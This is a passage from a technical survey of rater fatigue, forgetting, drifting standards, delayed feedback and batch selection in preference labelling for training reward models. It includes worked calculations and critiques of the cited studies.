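Thomas and colleagues suggest limiting the number of items a rater judges in a session or a day, but don't test a limit. We can work out when a break is worthwhile by comparing a rested rater who has less time with a tired one who has more.

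Let G(x) be the information that a rested rater provides in x hours of uninterrupted work. In a paid shift of S hours, a break of length b after T hours pays if

G(S − T − b) > G(S) − G(T)

The left side is what a fully rested rater provides in the time remaining after the break, and the right side is what the same rater would provide by continuing without one.

Suppose a rater makes 20 comparisons an hour over a four-hour shift, and the information per label falls steadily from 0.39 to 0.19 bits. Without a break, the rater provides 9.6 bits in the last two hours. If a 15-minute break after two hours fully restores the rater, the remaining hour and three-quarters provides 12.1 bits. The rater gives five fewer labels, but the whole shift provides 11% more information.

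This assumes that a rater recovers completely in 15 minutes. Hata and colleagues cite research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed and did worse after their breaks. In the example, the break is worth the time only if it restores at least 28% of the information per label that the rater has lost by then.

The value of a break also depends on how fast errors increase. For a rater who starts with a 15% error rate, the same break is worthwhile only if the rate would otherwise reach about 19% by the end of the shift. If the rate rose only from 11.6% to 12.5%, as it did over months among the raters who wrote questions and answers, the break would reduce the information from the shift by about 5%.

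For a long day with repeated breaks, the developer can look for the length of stint that gives the most information per paid hour, breaks included. The rater should stop when the information rate at that moment has fallen to the average for the whole cycle of work and rest. If the information per label starts at I₀ and falls by k an hour, the best stint is

T = −b + √( b² + 2bI₀ / k )

With the figures above (I₀ = 0.39, k = 0.05 and b = 0.25 hours), this gives about an hour and three-quarters, or 35 comparisons.

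These calculations assume the developer pays by the hour. If the developer pays per label, a break uses none of the labelling budget, so any recovery is a gain. But the rater isn't paid during the break, and so has a reason to keep working while tired.

### How active selection can tire raters

Active selection may make fatigue worse. It favours close comparisons, which take more thought than obvious ones, and it can pick many similar comparisons in a row. Mortágua's master's dissertation, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (2025), cites research in which repetitive tasks worsened fatigue.

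The Bing and Mechanical Turk studies don't show whether harder items tire raters faster, because neither deliberately varied difficulty. But even a modest effect would matter. Suppose the error rate rises from 15% to 20% over a shift of randomly chosen comparisons, but from 15% to 25% over a shift of actively selected ones. The selected comparisons would then need to be about 15% more informative, before allowing for errors, to match the random ones.

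A developer who expects raters to tire also has a reason to put the most valuable comparisons first. Suppose careful raters would split evenly on one comparison and 90% to 10% on another, and that raters err 15% of the time early in the session and 25% late. Asking about the even comparison early and the clearer one late then gives about 1.5 times as much information as the reverse order, by the information formula for constant error rates.

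However, sorting the queue this way makes fatigue hard to detect. Suppose rested raters err on 25% of close comparisons and 10% of clear ones, and fatigue adds 15 percentage points by the end of the session. If the close comparisons come first, the error rate is 25% at both the start and the end, so raters appear not to tire. If the close comparisons come last, the error rate rises from 10% to 40%, and fatigue appears twice as strong as it is. This second order can arise by accident when the reward model quickly learns the clear cases, leaving only close ones for later in the day.

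The developer can separate the two effects by placing a random fifth of the comparisons at random points in the session. Comparing similar items early and late then estimates the effect of fatigue alone. In the example with one tie and one clear comparison, this random placement would lose about 3.5% of the information that full sorting provides. Thomas and colleagues could interpret the rise in Bing's scores because the order of the pages was random.

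Putting the most valuable comparisons first has another drawback, because anchoring was strongest at the start of a session. A few warm-up items with known answers would protect those comparisons and let the developer measure the rater's error rate when fresh. Ten items at three minutes each would take half an hour, so the developer might use three or four and accept some remaining anchoring.

### Assigning work to rested raters

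A developer can send the next comparison to someone else instead of giving a tired rater a break. If one rater's error rate starts at 10% and rises by 2.5 percentage points an hour, and a colleague who hasn't started yet errs 15% of the time, the colleague becomes the better choice after two hours.

Mortágua built a recommender that assigns each item to the available rater with the highest predicted accuracy. It predicts each rater's current accuracy from their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, with extra weight on the categories that the model confuses.

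The test used three teams of 30 simulated raters, who classified items from five datasets, including wine ratings and handwritten digits. Their average accuracy was around 75%. Each simulated day had three periods, and a rater's fatigue depended on the number of labels they had given in the current period and the one before. The first 50 labels added one level of fatigue, and every 20 more added another. Each level reduced accuracy by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in the other. Mortágua chose these values because there were no measured ones in the literature.

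With the 2% penalty, the full recommender obtained 37% more correct labels than a version that used only past accuracy, and 16% more than one that used past accuracy and mood. With the 4% penalty, the gains were 42% and 24%. Compared with using past accuracy alone, the full recommender improved the trained models' accuracy by only 2.5% with the 2% penalty and 3.7% with the 4% penalty. Accuracy didn't improve on a breast cancer dataset that was easy for the model from the start.

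These gains are not evidence about real fatigue, because the recommender used the same fatigue rule as the simulation. Mortágua acknowledges that this made the result expected. A developer would have to estimate the rule from noisy data and might get it wrong. The rule also depends only on the number of labels, so 50 obvious items tire a simulated rater as much as 50 difficult ones.

The comparison also favours the recommender because a system that looks only at past accuracy keeps choosing the same few people. Someone who gave all 204 labels in one period would reach the eighth level of fatigue and lose 16% or 32% of accuracy. A limit of 49 labels per rater over any two periods would have prevented any fatigue, and the nine best raters could still have done all the work. Mortágua didn't test such a limit. Setting one requires only a rough idea of when fatigue begins, so it is the obvious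 baseline for a more complicated system.

### Shifts shared by many raters

Rotation and extra votes don't remove a shift that many raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress, for example from long exposure to distressing material, may cause such a shift. It suggests that stressed raters may come to prefer answers that immediately validate a user's feelings over answers that move on to practical help. This is a hypothesis, and the paper presents no data from preference raters.

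Their argument starts with a simple average. Let p₀ be the usual chance that a rater prefers the validating answer, δ the increase in that chance under strain, and f the share of labels that raters give under strain. The recorded preference is then

p₀ + fδ

If a fifth of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises those raters' preference for an output by 15 percentage points, a 50% preference is measured as 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions makes the 53% estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the shift, even if each rater judges independently.

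Under the Bradley-Terry model, the shift adds 0.12 to the score difference. Training the language model can then magnify this effect. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, training multiplies the odds of producing the validating answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Raters who share a workplace, a schedule or a run of upsetting prompts may also give correlated answers. The correlation makes the average shift harder to detect without changing its size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 1,000 raters, in groups of 200, provide one label each, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 labels are then only as informative as about 48 independent ones. The standard error of an evenly split preference rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage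 points, so a shift of 3 points would be indistinguishable from noise.

All of these values are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has shown the same effect in preference work. A model might also sound validating because its developer wanted it to. They propose auditing publicly available models, but an audit of outputs alone couldn't establish the cause. A direct test would check whether individual raters favour validating answers more as they see more distressing content, but companies keep the necessary records private. Stable preferences over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

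In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures fell by about 1.5 points almost overnight, when its usual daily variation was about 0.1. The change came mainly from raters in a few countries, and in most of those countries many people were observing a religious festival that had just begun. Thomas and colleagues suspect that fasting or disrupted routines affected the scores, but they can't confirm it. When they collected new labels later, the measure returned to normal.

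Thomas and colleagues recommend detecting and limiting such shifts by having raters judge some items again at a different time, and by collecting labels for competing systems at the same time. These precautions also apply to the comparisons a developer sets aside to test a reward model. If the same raters label them under the same conditions as the training data, both sets will contain the same shift, and the reward model will seem accurate.

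## Forgetting categories and drifting standards

Forgetting depends on what a rater has seen and when, so every comparison a developer chooses affects it. Research on this forgetting has studied simulated raters and people sorting tweets into categories, not people comparing AI outputs.

### Mistakes and slips

In *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022) borrow the distinction between mistakes and slips from the psychology of human error. People make a mistake when they haven't learned a category or have learned it wrongly. They make a slip when they have learned the category but don't recall it when it's needed.

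Their raters sorted tweets about hurricanes into four categories: damage to infrastructure, rescue and donations, affected individuals, and irrelevant. A rater who never understood that a tweet about a stranded family belongs under "affected individuals" makes a mistake. If another rater labels several such tweets correctly, then sees forty about damaged roads and files the next tweet about a stranded family under damage, the error is a slip.

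Mistakes and slips can produce the same wrong label, but the remedies differ. More examples, especially near misses that show where a category ends, reduce mistakes. Explaining the category again is unlikely to prevent slips, because the rater already understands it. Pandey and colleagues instead recommend ordering the items so that no category disappears for long or crowds out the others. Raters think too readily of a label they have just used many times, much like the anchoring described earlier, and may not think of one they haven't used for a while.

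### A memory curve for raters

Pandey and colleagues model slips by letting the chance of an error grow with t, the number of items since the rater last saw the category:

error probability = c / (1 + e^(s − kt))

Here c is the highest error rate the curve can reach, k sets how quickly errors rise, and s sets how late they rise. The "slow" forgetter has c = 0.75, s = 0.9025 and k = 0.0434. If this rater last saw the category 10 items ago, s − kt is 0.47, e^0.47 is 1.60, and the error probability is 0.75 / 2.60, or 29%. After 50 items, s − kt is −1.27, e^(−1.27) is 0.28, and the error probability is 0.75 / 1.28, or 59%. The "fast" forgetter has c = 1, s = 1 and k = 0.03.

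| Items since the category last appeared | Slow forgetting | Fast forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 27% |
| 10 | 29% | 33% |
| 20 | 37% | 40% |
| 50 | 59% | 62% |
| 100 | 73% | 88% |

The errors in the top row can't be due to forgetting, so the curve combines forgetting with other causes of error. The slow curve's ceiling of 75% is the error rate of someone guessing among four categories. A ceiling of 100% fits a rater who has forgotten that the category exists and so never picks it.

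The formula's shape also only roughly matches the theory behind it. Pandey and colleagues start from Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, in which people forget most in the first moments after learning, but their formula rises fastest later, at about 21 items for the slow forgetter and 33 for the fast one. They accept that another function might describe memory better.

It isn't clear where the slow forgetter's numbers come from. The 2022 paper attributes them to its crowd experiment, but *Modeling Human Annotation Errors to Design Bias-Aware Systems for Social Stream Processing* (Pandey, Castillo and Purohit, 2019) had already used the same numbers and described only a lab study. The crowd experiment also had no gap longer than 16 items, so it can't support the lower half of the table.

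### Tests with real raters

In the lab study, three graduate research assistants each labelled the same 800 tweets in order, without going back. The researchers inserted one to four irrelevant tweets after each relevant one to lengthen the gaps between tweets in the same category. The longer the gap, the fewer raters labelled the next tweet in that category correctly, and after the longest gaps none did.

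Few gaps were that long, since most categories recurred within ten items. Long gaps also occurred mainly in rare categories, which may be harder to rate. About 70% of the tweets in the sequence were irrelevant (an average of 2.5 for every relevant one), so a bored rater who started answering "irrelevant" by default would have produced much the same pattern without forgetting anything. One of the three raters also agreed poorly with the other two (kappa of 0.48 and 0.46), who had a kappa of 0.82 with each other.

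In the crowd experiment, Pandey and colleagues controlled the order of the tweets. They paid online raters $0.15 per short sequence, and each sequence included three target tweets from the rarest category, "affected individuals". One sequence placed two targets close together near the start and the third after a long gap. The other spaced them evenly, to test whether people learn a category as they go. The researchers also rotated which tweet appeared in each target position. After they removed people who had taken part more than once, 44 responses remained for the uneven sequence and 38 for the even one.

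| Sequence | Positions of the targets | Error, first target | Error, second target | Error, third target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven gaps (slips) | 4, 6 and 22 | 32% | 18% | 48% |
| Even gaps (mistakes) | 9, 13 and 17 | 13% | 25% | 18% |

In the uneven sequence, the error rate was significantly higher on the third target than on the first two (p = 0.03). The slow curve predicts a smaller rise than the one observed, from 23% on the second target to 34% on the third.

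However, the long gap also came last, so raters who were losing interest by the 22nd tweet would have made more mistakes there even with a perfect memory. In the even sequence, the third target came almost as late, at position 17, and only 18% of raters got it wrong. If the targets in the two sequences were equally hard, lateness alone doesn't explain the 48%. Pandey and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it is only a partial check. A proper test would put the long gap early for some raters and late for others.

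The test for mistakes was inconclusive. Pandey and colleagues expected errors to fall as raters learned the category, and they report a p-value of 0.07, but this overstates the evidence. The average error rate barely fell, from 19% on the first two targets to 18% on the third. The p-value makes sense only if the researchers counted anyone who missed either of the first two targets, as their method section describes. That method gives raters two chances to err early and one late, so it would suggest learning even if there was none. In the uneven sequence, the same method works against the hypothesis, so the result for slips is somewhat stronger than it looks.

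### Error-avoidance sampling

Pandey and colleagues use the memory model to decide which tweets a rater should see. Their method, error-avoidance sampling, handles tweets in batches as they arrive:

1. The classifier predicts a category for each tweet. The system keeps the tweets on which the classifier's confidence is between 30% and 70%, which is a form of uncertainty sampling.
2. From these, it drops every tweet that the classifier places in one particular category, the discarded category for that batch.
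3. The rater labels the remaining tweets, and the classifier retrains.
4. After each label, the system tests how well the retrained classifier predicts other recent labels, and charges the errors to the category of the tweet that the rater has just labelled.
5. Each category's score is its total charged errors multiplied by e^(−T), where T is the time between its last two appearances. The category with the highest score becomes the discarded category for the next batch.

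The aim is to stop a frequent category from making the rater forget the others. But e^(−T) falls fast as T grows. If T counts items, a category that appears every second item gets a factor of 0.14, and one that appears every tenth item gets 0.00005, about 3,000 times less. The charged errors would then hardly matter, and the rule would in effect skip whichever category is most common. It also does nothing to select tweets from a category the rater is about to forget.

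The researchers tested the method on tweets from Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, using simulated raters who forgot slowly, quickly or not at all. When raters forgot, the method trained better classifiers than random selection or plain uncertainty sampling on all three datasets, though the paper shows the scores only in a graph. It needed no extra labels, because it asks about fewer tweets than uncertainty sampling does. When raters never forgot, the three methods performed about equally.

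That last result suggests that the gain came from avoiding slips and not from a better choice of training data. But the simulated raters followed the same memory model that motivated the method, so the experiment shows only that the method would work if the memory model is right.

### ORIS

*ORIS* (Pandey, Zhu and Purohit, 2024) replaces the hand-written rule with one that a program learns by trial and error. Posts arrive one at a time, and a small neural network decides whether to send each to the rater or skip it. The network's input, called its state, combines a numerical summary of the post with the time since the rater last used each category, averaged over the last three uses. Its decisions can therefore depend on which categories the rater may be forgetting.

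During training, the network earns a reward that depends on the variety of the rater's last ten labels:

reward for asking = 5 × e^(δ(H − 1))

H is the entropy of the categories among those ten labels. The paper gives H in bits, which could reach 2.32 for five categories and raise the reward to about 196,000 even with δ = 8, the smaller of the two values tested. Its description of the rewards makes sense only if H runs from 0 to 1, so the figures below use that scale. If the last ten labels include two from each category, H is 1 and the reward is 5. If six come from one category and one from each of the others, H is 0.76, and with δ = 8 the reward falls to 0.75, compared with 0.01 for skipping a post.

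The reward in ORIS doesn't depend on whether the label was correct or helped the classifier learn. ORIS is therefore a method for keeping categories balanced, and it reduces raters' mistakes only because balance shortens the time between examples of the same category.

The researchers tested it on posts from Twitter and Reddit expressing five emotions, with a budget of 500 labels. The simulated raters forgot much more abruptly than those in the 2022 paper. One had an error rate of 5% when the category last appeared 20 items ago, 50% at 30 items and 95% at 40. For the other, the paper gives the error probability as

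max(1, e^(0.6t − 19))

This can't be right, because the larger of 1 and another number is at least 1, so the rater would always be wrong. The formula should use min instead of max. The simulations evidently used the correct version, since this rater labelled Reddit posts almost perfectly under ORIS.

The paper claims that ORIS improved the classifier by up to 55.7% on Twitter and 70.1% on Reddit, and the rater's labels by up to 38.3% and 44.2%. These are relative gains over the weakest result of a clustering method that the researchers ran once per setting. Compared with random selection, ORIS with δ = 8 raised the classifier's score by 9 to 16 points out of 100 on Twitter and 16 to 22 on Reddit.

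Those gains are still large, but much of the advantage may have nothing to do with memory. The score averages accuracy over the five emotions, counting each equally however rare it is. Only 4% of the Twitter posts expressed surprise, so 500 random labels would include only about 20 such posts. Any method that balances the categories would do better on this score. The researchers didn't test a rater who never forgets, as the 2022 paper did, so they can't tell how much of the advantage came from better balance and how much from fewer memory slips.

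ORIS also had help that the other methods lacked, because its network learned when to ask by training on 362,210 labelled tweets. A developer who already had that many labels would have little reason to save labelling effort on the next 500. But the network also worked on Reddit after training only on Twitter, so a developer might be able to reuse one from a similar task.

The same simulations suggest how ordinary active selection can encourage forgetting. On Reddit, labels collected by uncertainty sampling scored 8 to 11 points lower than labels collected at random. Once a classifier has learned a category, uncertainty sampling stops selecting examples of it, so the rater sees no more. If the classifier later becomes uncertain about the category again, the rater who labels the next example is out of practice.

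### Raters who need to see more before deciding

The memory curve assumes that raters start out knowing the categories. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) models the reverse case, in which a rater doesn't know how to treat some items until they have seen enough of them. Suppose a rater is sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball, and comes across a page selling basketball jerseys. The rater may answer "don't know" to this page and the next few like it, then settle on a rule and apply it to every jersey page from then on. Huang and colleagues call that moment an epiphany, and cite a 2014 study in which Kulesza and others observed it in people sorting documents.

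In their model, each new question about an undecided group of items has a fixed chance g of triggering the epiphany. The average wait is 1/g questions. If raters otherwise make no errors, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of questions the learner needs is at most

labels needed with an ideal rater + labels needed to learn the items the rater already understands + (3/g) ln(4/δ)

With g = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the last term is 131 questions. With g = 0.02, it is 657. If several groups are undecided, the rater needs a separate epiphany for each, and the number of extra questions grows slightly faster than the number of groups.

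This is the worst case. The actual number of extra questions depends on which items the rater can't yet judge. Huang and colleagues trained a program to tell handwritten fives from other digits, using a simulated rater who at first couldn't decide about one digit. When that digit was 3, which looks like a 5, and epiphanies were rare, active selection needed as many questions as random selection. When it was 1, active selection needed far fewer, however rare epiphanies were. Active selection concentrates on borderline items, so its advantage shrinks most when the rater can't yet judge those items.

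They suggest showing raters a screenful of similar items at once, without asking for labels, so that the epiphany comes sooner. A developer could do this when introducing a new guideline. Doing it for long would conflict with the advice on slips, because raters don't see any other category during a run of similar items. Showing related examples together at the start and spacing them out afterwards would serve both purposes.

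Huang and colleagues assume that raters abstain until they are sure and never change their minds. Most comparison interfaces require a choice, so an undecided rater would have to guess, and the developer would record mistakes instead of blanks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a real rater may begin to doubt a rule after adopting it.

### Standards that shift over days

A rater who remembers every category can still gradually shift the boundaries between them. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for such shifts in a project that lasted more than two months. Three university students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Each worked alone through a training set and seven batches of about 500 tweets.

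Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The researchers then grouped the tweets by the time between each tweet's first and last student label.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

With five categories, a kappa of 0.98 means that two students gave the same label about 98% of the time, and 0.65 means about 72%. Abdulmumin and colleagues call the time between two students' labels the strongest predictor of agreement. They suggest that students who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly.

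The table doesn't establish that standards drift, because it compares different people and so can't show whether any one student changed. The average time between labels also increased during the project, from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last, when two students were finishing just before an end-of-semester deadline. Two of the three had also begun to give longer runs of the same label, which suggests waning attention. Late tweets therefore had longer gaps and less engaged raters, and the researchers don't compare short and long gaps within a batch.

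The timing of the fall is also odd, because more than half of it came between the first two rows, and kappa then held steady for up to a day. If standards drifted over days, agreement should be nearly as high after half an hour as after half a minute. The students typically took 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, so to label 901 tweets within a minute of one another, they had to keep almost exactly in step. The software hid their labels from each other, but students working side by side could have talked. The fall from 0.80 to 0.65 after a day fits drifting standards best.

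Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all raters finish a batch within about 48 hours. This would probably raise agreement, but raters who work at the same time may also share a temporary bias. They also suggest having raters relabel a small fixed set of items from the training batch before each new batch. This is more informative, because a steady change in one rater's answers to those items shows that the rater's standard has moved.

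Hidden repeats can also measure drift, but only with at least two delays. The 68% self-agreement reported earlier, measured after three days, could reflect a changed standard or just close calls, since nobody repeated the comparisons on the same day. If raters matched their earlier choice 80% of the time after an hour and 68% after three days, the drop would suggest drift. Telling those rates apart takes about 105 repeats at each delay. Some raters will also remember their answer from an hour ago, which exaggerates the difference.

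### Giving old labels less weight

If standards have changed, a developer may want recent labels to count more. Pandey and colleagues' 2022 paper lists earlier methods for data streams that do this by training only on a recent window or by reducing each item's weight as it ages.

Suppose each new label reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, so the newest has weight 1, the one before it 0.99, then 0.98 and so on. The effective sample is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

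effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

As the developer buys more labels, the effective sample size approaches (1 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99), or 199, but never exceeds it.

To see when the loss is worthwhile, suppose the share of raters who prefer direct answers rises steadily from 50% to 60% over 10,000 labels, and the developer wants to estimate the current share. Old labels bias the estimate downward, and a small effective sample makes it noisy.

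| Weight lost per new label | Effective sample | Error from old labels | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 5.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.1% | 1,999 | 1.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 1% | 199 | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

Losing 0.1% per label is the best of the three. Losing 1% removes nearly all the error from old labels but replaces most of it with noise. The noise would be worse for a reward model, because 199 labels have to cover every subject and guideline.

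Weighting by age also treats all guidelines alike. If only a few comparisons a month involve legal questions, thousands of other labels will arrive between them, and the legal labels will lose almost all their weight even if the guidelines for legal questions haven't changed.

Giving older labels less weight helps only when the newer labels are better. If raters forget guidelines, their best labels are those they gave soon after training, and discounting old labels reduces the weight of the best ones. The Setswana project would be an example if its falling agreement reflected falling accuracy. A developer who sees answers change should therefore first find out why, for example by giving raters gold items from the original training. If raters now fail these, they need retraining and the older labels should keep their weight. If the developer has revised the guidelines, only the comparisons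 that depend on the revised parts need new labels.

### Discarding and recalling labels

A system can judge each label by whether it still helps, rather than reducing the weight of all labels at the same rate. Kapoor and Horvitz (2007), in *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning*, developed such a method for BusyBody, a Microsoft program that predicted when interrupting someone at a computer would be disruptive. Users occasionally reported whether they were busy. Their answers could stop being useful when their circumstances changed, then become useful again when the old circumstances returned.

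As each new case arrives, the system makes three kinds of decision. All three use the expected cost of the classifier's errors on the five most recent cases:

- **Asking.** It estimates how much a new label would save per case, multiplies this by the number of future cases and subtracts the price of asking. If a label would save one cent on each of 200 cases and asking costs $1, the net value is $1, so it asks.
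- **Discarding.** It works out the expected cost with each old label removed. If removing one lowers the cost from $3.00 to $2.40, it takes the label out of the training data and stores it.
- **Recalling.** It tests each stored label in the same way, and returns it to the training data if that would lower the cost. Recalling costs nothing, because the user has already answered.

Kapoor and Horvitz tested this on two weeks of data from each of two people. Mistaking a busy user for a free one cost $2, and the opposite mistake cost $1. Asking the user cost $2 when the user was busy and $1 otherwise.

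| User | Method | Questions asked | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Ask only | 109 | $316 | 66.2% |
| Program manager | Ask, discard and recall | 35 | $172 | 68.3% |
| Programmer | Ask only | 39 | $77 | 89.0% |
| Programmer | Ask, discard and recall | 12 | $34 | 85.6% |

The full method asked both users about a third as many questions and roughly halved the total penalty for errors and interruptions. For the programmer, it was less accurate than asking alone, so the penalty fell because it interrupted less. Two users are too few to say how often that would happen.

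The system has to estimate its own errors because it doesn't have the right answers for the five recent cases. A classifier that is confidently wrong will underestimate its errors and may discard the labels that contradict its predictions. A developer with a large reward model and thousands of comparisons would need far more than five recent cases to tell whether an old label is harmful.

The method also adapts to whatever answers people currently give. This suits BusyBody, whose users really are busier at some times than others. But Bing's raters gave lower scores before dawn, and a system that recalled the pre-dawn labels every night would reproduce that bias. For preference data, recalling labels makes more sense when the right answer itself changes back, such as when a developer reverses a change to the guidelines.

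### From categories to comparisons

In every experiment in this section, people assigned items to categories. A rater comparing two outputs can see both options on the screen, but can still forget a guideline for choosing between them, such as the earlier rule that an answer should admit it may be out of date. People seem likely to forget rarely used guidelines much as they forget rarely used categories, but the numbers from the tweet studies probably don't apply to guidelines.

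When raters forget a guideline, their highest possible error rate depends on how they would choose without it. If the better output usually has other merits too, they will still mostly choose correctly. If the guideline exists to counter a natural inclination, such as a preference for confident answers, they may be wrong most of the time. A developer should therefore expect the highest error rates on guidelines that go against raters' instincts.

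Nobody has established whether forgetting depends more on elapsed time or on the number of intervening items. Pandey and colleagues count items and acknowledge that they ignore absolute time. Fifty tweets at 10 seconds each take about eight minutes, while fifty comparisons of AI outputs at three minutes each take two and a half hours. If memory fades with time, raters of AI outputs will forget after far fewer items than the curve suggests. A developer also has to tag each comparison in advance with the guideline that decides it, so that the gap since that guideline last came up can be counted.

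A developer could test for forgetting directly with gold items that all depend on the same guideline. Half would come five comparisons after the guideline last applied, and half would come fifty after. Some raters would get the long gap early in the session and others late, so that fatigue affects both gaps equally. If the error rate were 15% after the short gap and 30% after the long one, about 60 gold items per gap would make the difference twice its standard error.

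Reminders take little enough time to be worth trying before the results are in. Suppose a rater errs 5% of the time with a guideline fresh in mind and 25% after a long gap. By the information formula for constant error rates, a label on a near-tie carries 81% as much information as a perfect one when the guideline is fresh and 25% as much after the gap. A 20-second reminder adds 11% to the time a three-minute comparison takes. If it fully restores the rater's memory, it yields more information per minute whenever the error rate without it would be above about 7%. The developer should also show reminders before some comparisons to which the guideline doesn't apply, or raters will learn to treat each reminder as a hint about the answer.

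## Late answers and selection in batches

People reacting to a robot or a game-playing program as it moves respond a moment after the behaviour, so the system may credit their reaction to the wrong action. Comparing two finished outputs avoids this problem because each answer belongs to a known pair, but the answer may arrive hours or days after the developer chose the question. Most research on either kind of delay uses simulated raters and control tasks rather than people judging text.

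### Crediting a late reaction to the right action

An agent (a program that takes a series of actions) may have taken further actions by the time a rater presses a button. TAMER, an early method by Knox and Stone for training agents on such reactions, assumes a distribution of reaction times and gives each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the rater was reacting to it. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), research on how long people take to respond in visual search tasks inspired the use of this distribution.

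Suppose an agent in a maze turns left, turns right and then goes forward, and a rater sends a "bad" signal during the forward move. If raters react to the current action 30% of the time, the previous one 60% and the one before that 10%, the forward move gets 0.3 of the blame, the right turn 0.6 and the left turn 0.1. A system that ignores delay assigns all the blame to the forward move, which is wrong 70% of the time. Assuming a fixed lag is simpler than using a distribution, and a version of TAMER in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) does this by crediting every signal to the action two steps earlier. In this example, a two-step lag would be right 10% of the time, and a one-step lag would be right 60% of the time.

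In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) gave their simulated raters these delay probabilities. The raters approved when the agent moved closer to its goal and disapproved otherwise. The learner didn't know the probabilities and assumed one third for each step. In the maze, adding the raters' signals directly to the game's own rewards helped when there was no delay. With delay, it did no better than using the game's rewards alone. DQN-TAMER, which learns to predict the raters' signals separately and relies on them less as training goes on, handled the delay best. Arakawa and colleagues also write that ignoring delay can make feedback harmful, but their results show only that its benefit disappeared.

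The experiment doesn't show how much the delay model contributed. Assigning each step a probability of one third gives the right action a third of the credit on average, barely more than the 30% it gets when the system ignores delay. Using the true probabilities would give it 46%. DQN-TAMER's advantage may therefore come mainly from keeping the two kinds of reward apart. Arakawa and colleagues didn't test a learner given the true distribution, or one whose assumed range missed the real delays, so we don't know how much a bad estimate would hurt performance.

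Later work has moved away from assumed distributions. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 people guide agents in three games by hovering a mouse over a rating scale, which gave a rating at every step. They used one constant delay and note that earlier studies report inconsistent delay windows. Ten minutes of feedback raised success rates by up to 30% over learning without a person, but that gain reflects the feedback as a whole and doesn't show that delays were constant.

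Assuming a constant delay works less well when a person only steps in after something goes wrong. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that people supervising a simulated agent sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake but waited to see if the agent would recover. The cause of an intervention could lie anywhere in the preceding 30 steps or so. Their method learns a penalty for each action by comparing stretches of behaviour with the Bradley-Terry model. A stretch that ended in an intervention should get a higher penalty than one that didn't, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant of errors during the first. An action that also appears in many stretches without an intervention therefore gets a small penalty. Supervisors report their tolerance afterwards. In simulations, the method did better than others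 that ignored delay.

### Why the top-scoring comparisons make a poor batch

Having raters compare finished outputs avoids this credit problem, but the developer still has to decide what to do while waiting for their answers. Retraining after every answer would make raters wait for each new question, which Kaufmann and colleagues note may not be practical. Developers therefore send out comparisons in batches.

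Most selection methods score each comparison as if it were the only one the developer would ask about. If the pool contains 50 versions of the same useful question, all 50 rank near the top. The answer to one would lower the scores of the other 49, but it arrives after the developer has paid for them.

Suppose outputs differ in detail and politeness, and the developer has the weak prior from earlier but no labels, so every comparison is a predicted tie. In comparison P, one output has 4 more units of detail. In Q, it has 4 more units of detail and 0.4 more of politeness. In R, it has 3 more units of politeness. The determinant used in D-optimal design starts at 1 and grows as follows:

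| Comparisons in the batch | Determinant |
|---|---|
| P | 5.0 |
| Q | 5.04 |
| R | 3.25 |
| P and Q | 9.2 |
| P and R | 16.25 |
| Q and R | 16.3 |

A developer who takes the two highest individual scores will send P and Q, and learn almost nothing about politeness. One who builds the batch step by step will start with Q, then add the comparison that increases the determinant most. That is R, which would multiply it by 3.2, while P would multiply it by 1.8. The determinant doesn't depend on the answers, so the developer can choose the whole batch before any arrive.

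Clustering is another way to avoid near-duplicates. The developer sorts high-scoring comparisons into groups with similar features and sends one from each group. With two groups, P and Q are in one and R is in the other. But swapping the two outputs in a comparison reverses the sign of every feature difference, so a clustering program may put two copies of the same question in different groups, whereas the determinant is the same in either order. A developer who uses clustering should first put every pair in a consistent order, such as listing the higher-scoring output before the other.

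### What goes stale while answers are out

A late label may add little because the reward model has already learned the same thing, as in the earlier example, or because the language model has changed. Suppose the language model answers simple questions with long essays on Monday and short paragraphs by Thursday. Labels that compare the essays will then be of little use for ranking the paragraphs.

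*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that labels on behaviour the current agent wouldn't produce are wasted, because training adjusts the agent using the rewards for what it does now. That is a little too strong, since a reward model can apply what it learns from old outputs to new ones, and it also needs to score outputs the agent may start producing next. But when labels are scarce, it is sensible to prioritise current behaviour.

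Their method, DUO, chooses pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour in three steps:

1. It calculates how likely the current agent would be to take the actions in each stored recording. Recordings with below-average likelihood drop out, and the rest are more likely to be chosen the further they are above average. An old recording can stay in use if the agent still behaves that way. DUO then cuts the chosen recordings into clips and pairs them at random.
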